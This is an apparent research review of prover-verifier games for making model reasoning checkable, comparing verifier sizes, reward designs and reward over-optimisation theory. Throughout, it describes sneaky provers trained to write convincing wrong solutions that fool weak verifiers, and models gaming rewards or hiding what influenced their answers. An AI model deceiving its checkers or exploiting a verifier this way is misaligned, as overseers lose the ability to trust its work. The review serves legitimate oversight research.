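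The researchers acknowledge that they could have stopped training the baseline earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read. They knew of no principled way to choose that point. The comparison therefore shows what can happen after long training, and may exaggerate the tradeoff between accuracy and readability that a developer would face.

Newer models show a related problem. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus for correctness alone. Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points, averaged over the two models and four sets of reasoning problems. But when a hint in the question changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint 1.8 points less often. The second figure measures whether the written reasoning reflects what influenced the answer, not whether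 a person can check that reasoning.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) come closer to testing checkability in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They gave two small models part of the reasoning from 12 larger ones and measured how often the small models finished the problem correctly. More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.39. There were clear exceptions, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, which ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. The 12 models differ in much more than how long they trained for correctness, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of that training.

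*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, which solved games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

### The two human studies

Kirchner and colleagues tested legibility in a pilot and a later main study, and the quality of the evidence differs a good deal between them.

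In the main study, 75 contractors judged solutions to GSM8K test problems. The solutions came from the starting model, the correctness-only baseline, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a whole solution was valid, without a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. The researchers assigned solutions at random, and each contractor saw a balance of correct and incorrect ones from every source. The study limited fatigue and learning by capping each contractor's work at four hours and not telling them whether their judgements were right.

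The study collected 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four contractors whose results they could not distinguish from guessing. They also excluded about a third of the problems in each round because the prover's solutions to them were all correct or all incorrect. The results therefore cover only problems that the prover gets right some of the time.

Over the rounds, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the end, the prover was much more accurate than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible. Legibility must therefore have fallen in the early rounds before it recovered. The game seems to have restored the legibility of human-style solutions while accuracy rose, but there is no sign that it made them easier to check than they were at the start.

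In the pilot, only 10 contractors judged solutions, with one minute for each. The solutions came from the sneaky prover and from provers rewarded only for the verifier's score. The more serious problem is that the contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so any change between rounds could reflect practice or fatigue, as the researchers acknowledge.

Contractors in the pilot became worse at judging sneaky solutions from later rounds, which is the evidence for the widely repeated claim that solutions that fool the small verifier also become harder for people to catch. Practice would have improved the contractors' judgments, but fatigue could explain the decline. The GPT-4 ratings give the claim some independent support, because they also suggest that the flaws became more localised.

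Two other results depend on pilot data. Contractors showed no significant improvement over rounds on solutions from provers rewarded only for the verifier's score, but fatigue could have hidden an improvement. The human results for a verifier as large as the prover also come from the pilot. The finding about helpful solutions in the main run does not depend on pilot data.

### Replications and related methods

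Kim and Lee reproduced the 2024 game as a baseline for their own method, using the same two base models for both. To speed up training, they told the sneaky prover the correct answer so it would know what to avoid without solving the problem. They also rescaled the verifier's scores in the reward, replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm, and trained the verifier with cross-entropy.

The main features of the earlier run reappeared in Kim and Lee's. The helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through a round. In round 4, the sneaky prover failed to match the helpful prover's score after eight passes through the data, and Kim and Lee stopped there. This failure is consistent with a more robust verifier, but they did not run separate sneaky-only attacks, so shared weights or a weak attacker could also explain it.

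The gain in accuracy was much smaller than in the original. The helpful prover reached 22.3% on the test set, compared with 9.6% for the untrained model and 57.0% for a model trained only to solve the problems. The gain was about a quarter of the difference between those two models, whereas OpenAI reported half. Kim and Lee suspect that part of the shortfall came from making the prover write its checkable solution without reasoning separately first. They also did no human study, so the 2024 experiment is still the only evidence that people benefit.

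Some extensions give the adversary a different goal. The sneaky prover in the 2024 game tests soundness, but the sneaky model in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* tests completeness. It finds evidence that is sufficient to answer a question but difficult to use, and tries to make the answering model abstain. If it succeeds, the answering model has rejected something it should have accepted.

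Tandem training removes the adversary and the learned verifier. A strong model and a frozen weak one write a single solution together, with one of them chosen at random to write each word, and the strong model earns reward only if the final answer is correct. It therefore has to write steps that the weak model can continue. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, tested this on GSM8K with two versions of Llama-2-7B. The stronger one had learned a special notation for calculations that the weaker one did not use. Within 20 updates, its use of the notation fell from 99% to 0%, and it remained more accurate than the weaker model.

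Jiao and colleagues extended the method to competition mathematics, which is harder than GSM8K, using Qwen3-4B. On its own, the tandem-trained model was about as accurate as one trained only for correctness. When each alternated reasoning steps with the weak model, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score (the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts), while the correctness-only model kept 94.3%. This is encouraging because the model became easier to work with and showed no clear loss of accuracy.

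But as Jiao and colleagues point out, a successful handoff does not prove that the weak model understands the reasoning. The weak model may correct an error or solve part of the problem on its own. Tandem training also never rewards the strong model for a convincing wrong solution, so the weak model gets no practice at rejecting one.

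## Which verifier sizes have been reported to work?

Kirchner and colleagues compared a wide range of verifier sizes, and no later study of a prover-verifier game seems to have done the same. With their main reward, training went well when the verifier had between 1/1000 and about 1/63 of the prover's pretraining compute. It failed in different ways at 1/10,000 and at equal size. These results all come from one family of models and one kind of mathematics problem, so they are stronger evidence that a wide gap can work than that any particular ratio is best.

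### The sweep with the main reward

The researchers kept the prover the same and changed only the verifier's size. Training dynamics remained largely unchanged for verifiers with between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹·⁸ (about 1/63) of the prover's compute, a roughly 16-fold range. If a developer scales parameters and training text together, these verifiers have between about 1/32 and 1/8 of the prover's parameters.

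At a verifier size of 10⁻⁴, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. The published sample is a round 0 solution to the problem about Aliya, where the correct answer is 45. It opens with many sentences about defining useful concepts and notations, then treats the ages as dollar amounts. It calculates 3 × 5 as 190, then adds 300 and 190 to get 385, which it gives as the answer. The researchers don't specify which role the prover was playing, but this solution would be a failure even for a sneaky prover, whose flaws should be subtle.

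When the verifier was the same size as the provers (10⁰), the provers became accurate but wrote solutions that were hard to read, much as they do when trained for correctness alone. The verifier also did not become more robust in later rounds.

### Attacks on verifiers of different sizes

Among the smaller verifiers, those with more compute were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues ran their three sneaky-only attacks on verifiers of several sizes, taken from five rounds of training. After round 0, no attack on the 10⁻² verifiers succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three attacks on the 10⁻³ verifiers kept succeeding until round 4.

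The 10⁻² verifier was hard to exploit within the limit of 8,000 steps, but it may still have had weaknesses. The test was nevertheless demanding. The rounds that produced these verifiers seem to have lasted 4,000 steps, so each attacker could train for up to twice as long as the provers whose solutions the verifier had learned from.

Judged on robustness alone, 10⁻² looks better than 10⁻³. But the main human study used solutions from the 10⁻³ run, and the researchers report no human judgements at 10⁻². Training with a verifier that is harder to fool might also make the prover's solutions more readable, but nobody has tested this.

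### The sweep with convincingness alone

In a separate set of runs, with verifier sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁰, the prover was not assigned a role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score. Each round ended when the prover's average training accuracy over the last 80 steps fell below 20%. The next verifier then trained on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole round.

The number of training steps before accuracy collapsed, a measure of the verifier's robustness, generally rose over the rounds, although it fell back somewhat for the verifier 10⁻³ times the prover's size. It rose most for verifiers between 3 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻² times the prover's size, and less for those at 10⁻³ or below and for the verifier as large as the prover. Up to a relative size of 10⁻², larger verifiers also needed fewer rounds before a prover could train for 8,000 steps without collapsing. Provers trained against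 larger verifiers reached a higher peak accuracy.

The best sizes here therefore cover a narrower range than the sizes that worked with the main reward. The equal-size verifier did relatively poorly in both sweeps, so its failure in the first is less likely to have been chance. But the two sweeps use the same model family and problems, so they are not independent tests.

The gains in robustness also did not fully carry over to other attacks. When the researchers used the two role-based rewards to attack verifiers of 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³ from these runs, robustness improved over the rounds in only some cases. Accuracy on the balanced best-of-n test did improve at 3 × 10⁻³.

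There is no good evidence that this training helps people. The pilot study found no significant improvement, but it used a verifier with a relative size of roughly 10⁻³, which is below the range that gained the most. Verifiers in that range have not been tested with people.

### What the sweep leaves open

For the main reward, Kirchner and colleagues report no results between 10⁻¹·⁸ and 10⁰, a 63-fold gap in compute, much wider than the 16-fold range that worked. Training might start to fail at 1/50, or it might work until the two models are almost equal. The lower limit is easier to place and should lie between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³.

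Poor settings could also have caused the failures. The researchers tuned the verifier's data mixture only at the 10⁻³ size, then used the same mixture at other sizes. They took settings such as the learning rate and the KL penalty from ChatGPT's post-training. They accept that the smallest and largest verifiers might have worked with better settings, although they suspect more basic causes.

Tuning probably does not explain the whole pattern. They tuned the data mixture for one verifier, and it also worked for a verifier with 16 times the compute. They tuned the convincingness-only runs at 10⁻³, yet larger verifiers gained more from those runs. The settings could still have been bad at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁰.

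The researchers also varied the length of training. They trained the prover for 8,000 steps per round at both sizes that failed, but for 4,000 in some of the runs that worked. Longer rounds give the prover more time to exploit a weak verifier, so they could explain part of the difference in outcomes. The researchers saw no qualitative difference between rounds that ended early and rounds of fixed length, which somewhat eases this concern.

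The paper mentions no random seeds or repeated runs, so the result for each size may come from a single run. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different results from the same settings. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the failure at 10⁻⁴ than for the success between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹·⁸, where runs at different sizes gave similar results.

The evidence for poor legibility is thin at both extremes of verifier size. At equal size, the evidence includes contractors' judgements, but these come from the flawed pilot. The caption of the equal-size sample also names a very small verifier, probably because of a copying error. At 10⁻⁴, the evidence consists of accuracy curves and the sample about Aliya, with no human judgements. That sample is bad enough that a human study would probably have added little.

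These results are hard to use for choosing a verifier because the prover stayed the same size throughout, so the verifier's relative size and absolute ability changed together. The smallest verifier may have failed because the prover was 10,000 times larger, or because the verifier was too weak to follow grade-school mathematics from any prover. Pairing the same verifier with a prover a tenth as large, which would raise the verifier-to-prover size ratio to 10⁻³, could separate these explanations. If training still failed, the ratio would not be the main problem.

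Other researchers cannot simply copy the absolute sizes either, because OpenAI did not disclose them, as Kim and Lee point out.

### A small verifier that was better at mathematics

Kim and Lee's pairing seems at first to fall in the gap between 1/63 and 1. Their verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, has about 0.2 times as many parameters as their prover, Llama-2-7b-chat. But the verifier's developers trained it on much more text, which they count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 2 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2 Technical Report*, report 7 trillion for Qwen2-1.5B. Multiplying parameters by tokens gives a compute ratio of approximately

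(1.5 × 7) / (7 × 2) = 10.5 / 14 = 0.75.

On the scale of the 2024 sweep, the two models are therefore almost the same size. The estimate is rough, since counting only the 1.2 billion parameters that Qwen2-1.5B has outside its embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) lowers the ratio to 0.6. Both ratios are far above 1/63.

The verifier was more capable than even the compute ratio suggests. On GSM8K, Qwen2-1.5B scores 58.5%, while the base version of Llama-2-7B scores 14.6%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the scores are 21.7% and 2.5%. Qwen2-1.5B even scores slightly higher on GSM8K than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, for which Touvron and colleagues report 56.8%. A likely reason is that Yang and colleagues greatly increased the amount of high-quality mathematics and code in Qwen2's training data.

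These scores are not perfectly comparable. The Qwen2 developers gave their models five worked examples on GSM8K, while the Llama 2 developers gave theirs eight. Kim and Lee also used the chat version of Llama, not the base version. The chat model was probably no stronger than the base model, though, because it solved fewer than a tenth of Kim and Lee's test problems before training. Even after training for correctness alone, it only came close to Qwen2-1.5B's published score.

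The scores measure how well a model solves problems, not how well it checks solutions. But for many of these problems, the smaller model may not have needed the prover's explanation, and Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of the game excludes that situation.

It is unclear whether this pairing worked. In the version where the prover rewrites another model's solution, Kim and Lee report that solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but they did no human study. Their published example asks for the total number of books a library lends over two days, if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. By round 8, the helpful solution calculates 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky solution has the same two steps but answers 126. A reader has to do the addition themselves to tell which solution is right. A verifier that is good at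 arithmetic might not need that step written out, but one example cannot establish that this is why it disappeared.

Kim and Lee's rerun of the 2024 game with the same two models also gave mixed results. The sneaky prover failed in round 4, roughly when OpenAI would end training and count the verifier as robust. This seems to conflict with the 2024 result at equal size, where robustness did not improve. But even when it knows the correct answer in advance, a prover that starts out solving a tenth of the problems may be a poor adversary for a verifier that can solve more than half.

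Kim and Lee found only limited improvements in legibility in a preliminary trial with a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, but they give no figures. The verifier's small size may not explain this result, because its developers trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which gives an estimated compute ratio of (0.5 × 12) / 14, or 0.43. That is more than 400 times the ratio that worked in the 2024 main run. Qwen2-0.5B also scores 36.5% on GSM8K and 10.7% on MATH, well above the base Llama model.

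The 0.43 figure probably overstates the small verifier's capacity, because Yang and colleagues obtained the extra 5 trillion tokens by relaxing their quality standards and found no significant improvement over training on 7 trillion. Even so, if this verifier was too weak, the reason cannot be a low ratio of verifier compute to prover compute.

### The pairings compared

The table covers the pairings that researchers have trained on grade-school mathematics. Ratios give the verifier's size divided by the prover's.

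| Pairing and reward | Measure of size | Ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, main reward | Pretraining compute | 10⁻⁴ | Unstable training, weak provers, degenerate solutions |
| Same | Same | 10⁻³ | Accuracy and robustness rose; some attacks succeeded until round 4 |
| Same | Same | 10⁻² | No attack succeeded after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| Same | Same | 10⁻¹·⁸ | Dynamics largely unchanged from 10⁻³ |
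| Same | Same | 10⁰ | Accurate provers, poor legibility, no gain in robustness |
| Kirchner and colleagues, convincingness alone | Pretraining compute | 10⁻³ and below | Smaller gains in robustness |
| Same | Same | 3 × 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | Largest gains in robustness |
| Same | Same | 10⁰ | Smaller gains in robustness |
| Kim and Lee, rewriting a solution, Qwen2-1.5B verifier | Parameters; estimated compute | 0.2; 0.75 | Answers preserved, second-round attack took longer, no human study |
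| Kim and Lee, rerun of the 2024 game, Qwen2-1.5B verifier | Parameters; estimated compute | 0.2; 0.75 | Accuracy fell late in rounds; sneaky prover failed in round 4 |
| Kim and Lee, preliminary trial, Qwen2-0.5B verifier | Parameters; estimated compute | 0.07; 0.43 | Limited improvement in legibility, no figures |

Other work provides little evidence for the range between 1/63 and 1. Hammond and Adam-Day also trained provers and verifiers, but they used one pair of model sizes for each task, so their results cannot isolate the effect of size. *Trust but Verify* uses off-the-shelf models without training them in the game, so it provides no evidence about whether training is stable. Research on training a generator alongside a critic may contain useful comparisons under different names.

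Openly available models would be enough for a better test. In the Qwen2 family, a 0.5B verifier and a 72B prover have an estimated compute ratio of about 1/84, inside the range that worked in 2024. A 1.5B verifier raises the ratio to about 1/48, just above that range. With a 7B prover, the same two verifiers give ratios of about 1/8 and 1/5. GSM8K scores are 36.5% for the 0.5B model, 58.5% for the 1.5B, 79.9% for the 7B and 89.5% for the 72B, so the verifier would be the weaker model in each pairing.

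## Why might a verifier that is too small or too large make training fail?

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that training failed for different reasons with their smallest and largest verifiers. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions. With a verifier as large as the prover, the sneaky prover may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. The researchers tested neither conjecture, and other explanations also fit their results. A small verifier might rely on surface cues, a large one might solve the problem itself and ignore the explanation, and poor training settings could make training fail at either size.

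### When the task is beyond the verifier

If a verifier can't check a task at all, clearer solutions and more rounds of training won't help. *Trust but Verify* gives a formula for a verifier that questions a prover repeatedly. If a wrong claim survives each exchange with probability q, it survives T exchanges with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.5, the chance that the verifier accepts the claim after five exchanges is at most about 3%. If the verifier can't recognise the error, q is 1 and the bound stays at 100% for any number of exchanges.

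A verifier can check solutions to a problem it cannot solve. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. They are hard to find but easy to check. On new graphs, the model ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but could not generate any correct routes. The minimum capacity therefore depends on how hard it is to check a solution, which may be much easier than finding one.

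### A controlled test with graphs

Hammond and Adam-Day ran the cleanest test of this idea with their graph-comparison task, because they could work out in advance what a verifier could do alone, given its architecture. They generated 10,000 pairs of random graphs with 7 to 11 points each. Half of the pairs were isomorphic, meaning the two graphs were the same apart from how their points were labelled.

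The Weisfeiler-Leman test compares two graphs, starting with every point the same colour. In each round, a point gets a new colour that depends on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. The first round separates points with different numbers of neighbours, and the second also accounts for how many neighbours those neighbours have. If the two graphs ever have different counts of any colour, they are not isomorphic. The test cannot distinguish some non-isomorphic pairs, such as a hexagon and two separate triangles, where every point has exactly two neighbours and so all points always share the same colour.

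Each layer of the verifier's graph network likewise combines a point's state with its neighbours' states, so two layers can do no more than two rounds of the test. Among the non-isomorphic pairs, 10% needed one round, 20% needed two and 70% needed more. A two-layer verifier that accepts every pair it can't tell apart would therefore be right on all of the isomorphic half and 30% of the other half, or about 65% of all pairs. To do better without the prover's help, it would have to guess from the kinds of graph that tend to appear in each half.

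The five-layer prover can tell more graphs apart. In the protocol that worked best, the verifier can choose a random point in one graph and query the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can supply a good match, the graphs are probably isomorphic.

Hammond and Adam-Day varied the verifier's depth and width, using 10 random seeds, and compared the trained prover with one that sent random messages. Only the larger verifiers solved the task. The trained prover helped most when the verifier couldn't solve the task alone but could once it had learned to question the prover.

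This is good evidence for a lower limit on capacity, and it suggests that a prover helps a verifier less when the verifier can already do the task. But the large verifiers stayed accurate, and the prover's messages only named points in a graph, so there were no written explanations that could become unreadable. The experiment therefore can't explain the poor legibility that Kirchner and colleagues saw when the prover and verifier were the same size.

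Too little data can also make a verifier look too small. In a separate test, accuracy rose abruptly when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs, so a verifier with enough layers might have failed on a smaller dataset.

Verifier depth made no such difference under the other three protocols. In the 2021 game's format, the verifier sends no messages, so it can't choose a point and ask about it. In debate and in a version with two cooperating provers, it can ask, but the strategy is harder to learn with more than one prover. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore attribute the result mainly to this particular task. Their explanation accounts for why the prover didn't help, but less clearly for why deeper verifiers didn't at least do better alone.

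### Surface cues

A small verifier might be able to check a task in principle but learn something easier, such as a preference for long or formal solutions. It would then do well on ordinary solutions but fail once the prover learned to write incorrect solutions with those features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a related pattern in language models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

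The degenerate solution from the run with the smallest verifier has a long, padded opening, which fits this explanation, but this is an inference from one sample. Kirchner and colleagues discuss surface cues for a different reason, which is that the verifier may learn to recognise the role instead of judging correctness if helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style. That can't explain this sample because it comes from round 0, before the verifier had trained on solutions from either role.

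Besides size, the way a verifier calculates its score can also affect how much it relies on such cues. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model built from the same language models, with the same data and training loss. One kind adds a scoring layer on top of the model's internal representation of a response. The other calculates the score from the probability the model assigns to the response's exact words. The second kind relied more on particular words and was usually less accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. Two verifiers of the same size could therefore differ a good deal in how easily a prover can fool them.

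### Over-optimisation and the size of the reward model

Earlier work on reward models, which score a language model's responses, measured how size affects this kind of failure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then trained a language model to score well with a proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

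R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far training has moved the language model. The coefficient α was nearly the same for every proxy, while β fell as the proxies got larger.

The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.7. If β is 0.4 instead, the score peaks at 1.79, when d = 4.5. A modest drop in β therefore allows much more training before the score starts to fall.

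This supports the idea that small verifiers fail because the prover exploits them too soon. The trend had a lower limit, since it did not hold for two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which performed close to chance.

Large proxies caused no comparable problem. The trend stayed smooth as the proxies grew past the language model's 1.2 billion parameters. When Gao and colleagues replaced that model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tried only two language model sizes, but the result suggests that a verifier's absolute ability matters more than its size relative to the prover.

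The amount of data used to train the verifier also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. In their theory, the safe KL divergence also grows with log M, so training against a verifier that had little data needs to stop earlier. They tested the law by selecting or reweighting existing responses, not by training a language model against the proxy.

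### When a verifier's errors take over

Recent theory helps explain why training can go well for a while and then collapse. *Rate or Fate?* models a learner that produces good and bad responses and receives reward whenever a verifier accepts one. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the direction of learning depends on

J = TPR − FPR,

where TPR is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts and FPR is the share of incorrect ones. If J is positive, bad responses become rarer. If it is negative, they take over.

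Suppose a weak verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones. J, the difference between these rates, is 0.3, so training still improves accuracy. If the prover then finds a style that gets 95% of its incorrect solutions accepted, J falls to −0.05 and accuracy starts to drop. This matches the runs in which Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, where accuracy peaked and then collapsed. The example applies less directly to their main reward, which also depends on whether the answer is correct.

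A verifier can make many errors without causing training to collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that passed some faulty programs but still favoured correct ones overall. As the theory predicts, training did not amplify the errors, although close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to programs with real bugs. A sneaky prover would be a harder challenge, because these tests stayed the same throughout training and nobody deliberately rewarded the model for writing faulty code.

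Rising reward can also hide falling accuracy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. If it accepts 60% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, 48% of all responses are correct. Raising acceptance to 70% increases the reward, but if 35% of the accepted responses are now wrong, accuracy falls to 45.5%. As wrong responses make up more of the accepted ones, they also have more influence on the next update, which can speed up the decline in accuracy.

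One paper proves that nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier is accepting incorrect responses. The record contains the problems, the responses and the verifier's decisions, and it would look the same if every accepted response were correct. Detecting the errors requires correctness labels from outside the record. In the paper's experiments, adding such labels for some responses reduced accepted errors and increased accuracy.

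The pattern of errors matters too. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers, each group responding to one mathematics problem. The verifiers were fixed rules for comparing answers, and their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a group. The effective number of independent answers was therefore only

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7.

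Sampling more answers to the same problem would do little to average out such errors. Xin acknowledges that some of the clustering may just reflect how hard each problem is. According to Xin, Egashira and colleagues (2026) found that systematic verifier errors can make training stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors and not on their overall rate. A verifier's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is capable enough for the game.

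### Why a fixed reward model is only a partial analogy

A fixed reward model keeps its weaknesses throughout training. In the prover-verifier game, the next verifier trains on successful attacks, along with the results of a program that checks the final answer. Those results supply the outside information that Moya and colleagues show is necessary. But the program checks only the final answer, so retraining won't teach the verifier to reject faulty steps that still lead to a correct answer.

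The new data also differs from an ordinary sample. Aouad and colleagues assume that researchers choose the comparisons without knowing the rewards, whereas the game concentrates on solutions that recent provers wrote to fool a verifier. These may be more useful than the same number of random solutions. But a sneaky prover earns reward for being wrong, so it may find weaknesses that ordinary optimisation would miss. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their scaling laws might not hold for models that are.

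They did extend their formula to periodic retraining. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model at each stage, the formula becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit of retraining is βd log k, so small reward models, which have the largest β, should benefit most. However, Kirchner and colleagues found that medium-sized verifiers gained more robustness than the smallest ones in the runs that rewarded convincingness alone.

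Robustness and gold score are different measures, so this is not a direct contradiction. The formula holds α and β constant across stages, but retraining in the game is meant to make the verifier harder to exploit. A very small verifier may be unable to learn enough from the new examples. The formula also adds up the distance from each stage, whereas Kirchner and colleagues reset the prover to its original weights after every round.

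### When the verifier is too similar to the prover

Kirchner and colleagues' conjecture about large verifiers depends on the verifier being similar to the prover. If it is right, a verifier from the prover's own model family should be easier to fool than an equally capable one from another developer.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, having models check their own answers, answers from the same model family and answers from other families. Among 12 of these models, a verifier was more likely to accept wrong answers from a solver whose solutions resembled its own. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

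These results suggest that similar models share blind spots. They don't show that a prover can predict and exploit those blind spots, because the researchers asked the solvers for correct answers and did not train either model for the game. A sneaky prover also doesn't need to predict a verifier's mistakes. It receives a score for every attempt, so it can find weaknesses in any verifier by trial and error, and similarity might only make that search faster.

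The evidence from the game itself is limited. All of Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers, including the ones that worked, came from the prover's family, so a shared family can't be the whole explanation. Kim and Lee's sneaky prover failed against a verifier from another developer, which fits the conjecture, but the simpler explanation may be that the prover was weak at mathematics.

### When the verifier can solve the problem itself

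Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of the game excludes verifiers that can solve the problem themselves. Such a verifier has little need of the prover's explanation. Kirchner and colleagues do not offer this as a reason why training failed when the prover and verifier were the same size, but the inference fits well because it would explain why those provers were accurate but hard to read. If the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes, that would explain why robustness did not improve, but not why legibility was poor.

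Lu and colleagues found that better solvers tended to be more accurate verifiers, as we would expect if verifiers partly solve the problems themselves. They also found that GSM8K is among the tasks easier to check than to solve. A verifier could therefore learn to follow the steps of a solution, but training is unlikely to teach it this if it can already find the answer.

This explanation accounts less well for the lack of improvement in robustness, because a verifier that can produce the correct answer should be hard to fool. But the sneaky prover could concentrate on the problems the verifier gets wrong, and retraining on solutions to other problems might not help much with those.

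Researchers could test this by keeping a solution's final answer but replacing its steps with irrelevant or faulty ones. If a large verifier's score barely changed while a small one's fell, the large verifier would be relying mainly on the answer.

### Could poor settings explain the failures?

Poor settings are a serious alternative explanation, especially for the smallest verifier. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They also found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training roughly doubles d, the square root of that divergence. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and falls to 0.83 when d is twice as large.

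The smallest verifier in the 2024 sweep was trained with long rounds and the same small KL penalty as the others, so it may have needed a stronger penalty or shorter rounds rather than more capacity.

Long rounds may also have hurt legibility when the verifier was the same size as the prover, as they did in the correctness-only baseline. But round length can't be the full explanation, because the equal-size verifier also did relatively poorly in the convincingness-only runs, where each round ended when accuracy collapsed. A poor data mixture is still a possible cause in those runs.

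## How does the prover's reward affect training?

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover. The one they used in their main runs breaks both conditions of their theorem, yet training went better with it than with a reward designed to satisfy them. They suspect that the latter reward made helpful and sneaky solutions too different in style, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. Their measurements fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

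### The three rewards

All three rewards start from V, the verifier's score for a solution. The main one, signed relative convincingness, first subtracts the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. If V′ is this centred score, the reward is:

- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution is role-aligned
- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution is not role-aligned
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

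The second, correctness-gated convincingness, uses the score without centring it:

- V if the solution is role-aligned
- −2 if it is not

The third reward is V alone. The prover has no assigned role and earns reward only for convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues call repeated rounds of training with this reward "iterative goodharting".

The theorem's first condition is that any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one. The second is that, among role-aligned solutions, a more convincing one earns more. The gated reward meets both conditions as long as every score stays above −2, which was the case in practice. A reward based on convincingness alone meets only the second, since a correct and an incorrect solution with the same score earn the same reward.

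Under the signed reward, a misaligned solution slightly above the average can earn more than an aligned one below it. Aligned solutions below the average all earn −1, however convincing they are.

Suppose the helpful prover makes four attempts at a problem and their scores average zero, so that V and V′ are the same.

| Solution | Score | Signed reward | Gated reward | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
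| Correct | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Incorrect | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

Under the signed reward, a convincing wrong answer earns more than an unconvincing right one, which is not allowed under the theorem. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately prioritised convincingness over role alignment in this way. But the reversal is limited because a wrong answer with a centred score above 1 earns less than −1, so a wrong answer earns the most when its score is only just above the average.

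The reversal may also do less harm than the table suggests. Reinforcement learning makes a solution more likely if its reward is higher than expected. If we take the expected reward to be the average of the four rewards, it is −0.25 for the signed reward. Only the convincing correct solution gets more than that, so both of the solutions in the wrong order become less likely. For the gated reward the average is −0.75, so the unconvincing correct solution also becomes slightly more likely. The gated reward therefore trains the helpful prover to be correct even when it is unconvincing, while the signed reward mostly trains it to be correct and convincing together.

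### What happened under the gated reward

Kirchner and colleagues trained with the gated reward at a relative verifier size of 10⁻³. Each round ended when the sneaky prover's accuracy was below 5% and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The sneaky prover should need more steps to catch up as the verifier becomes more robust, but the number of steps fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

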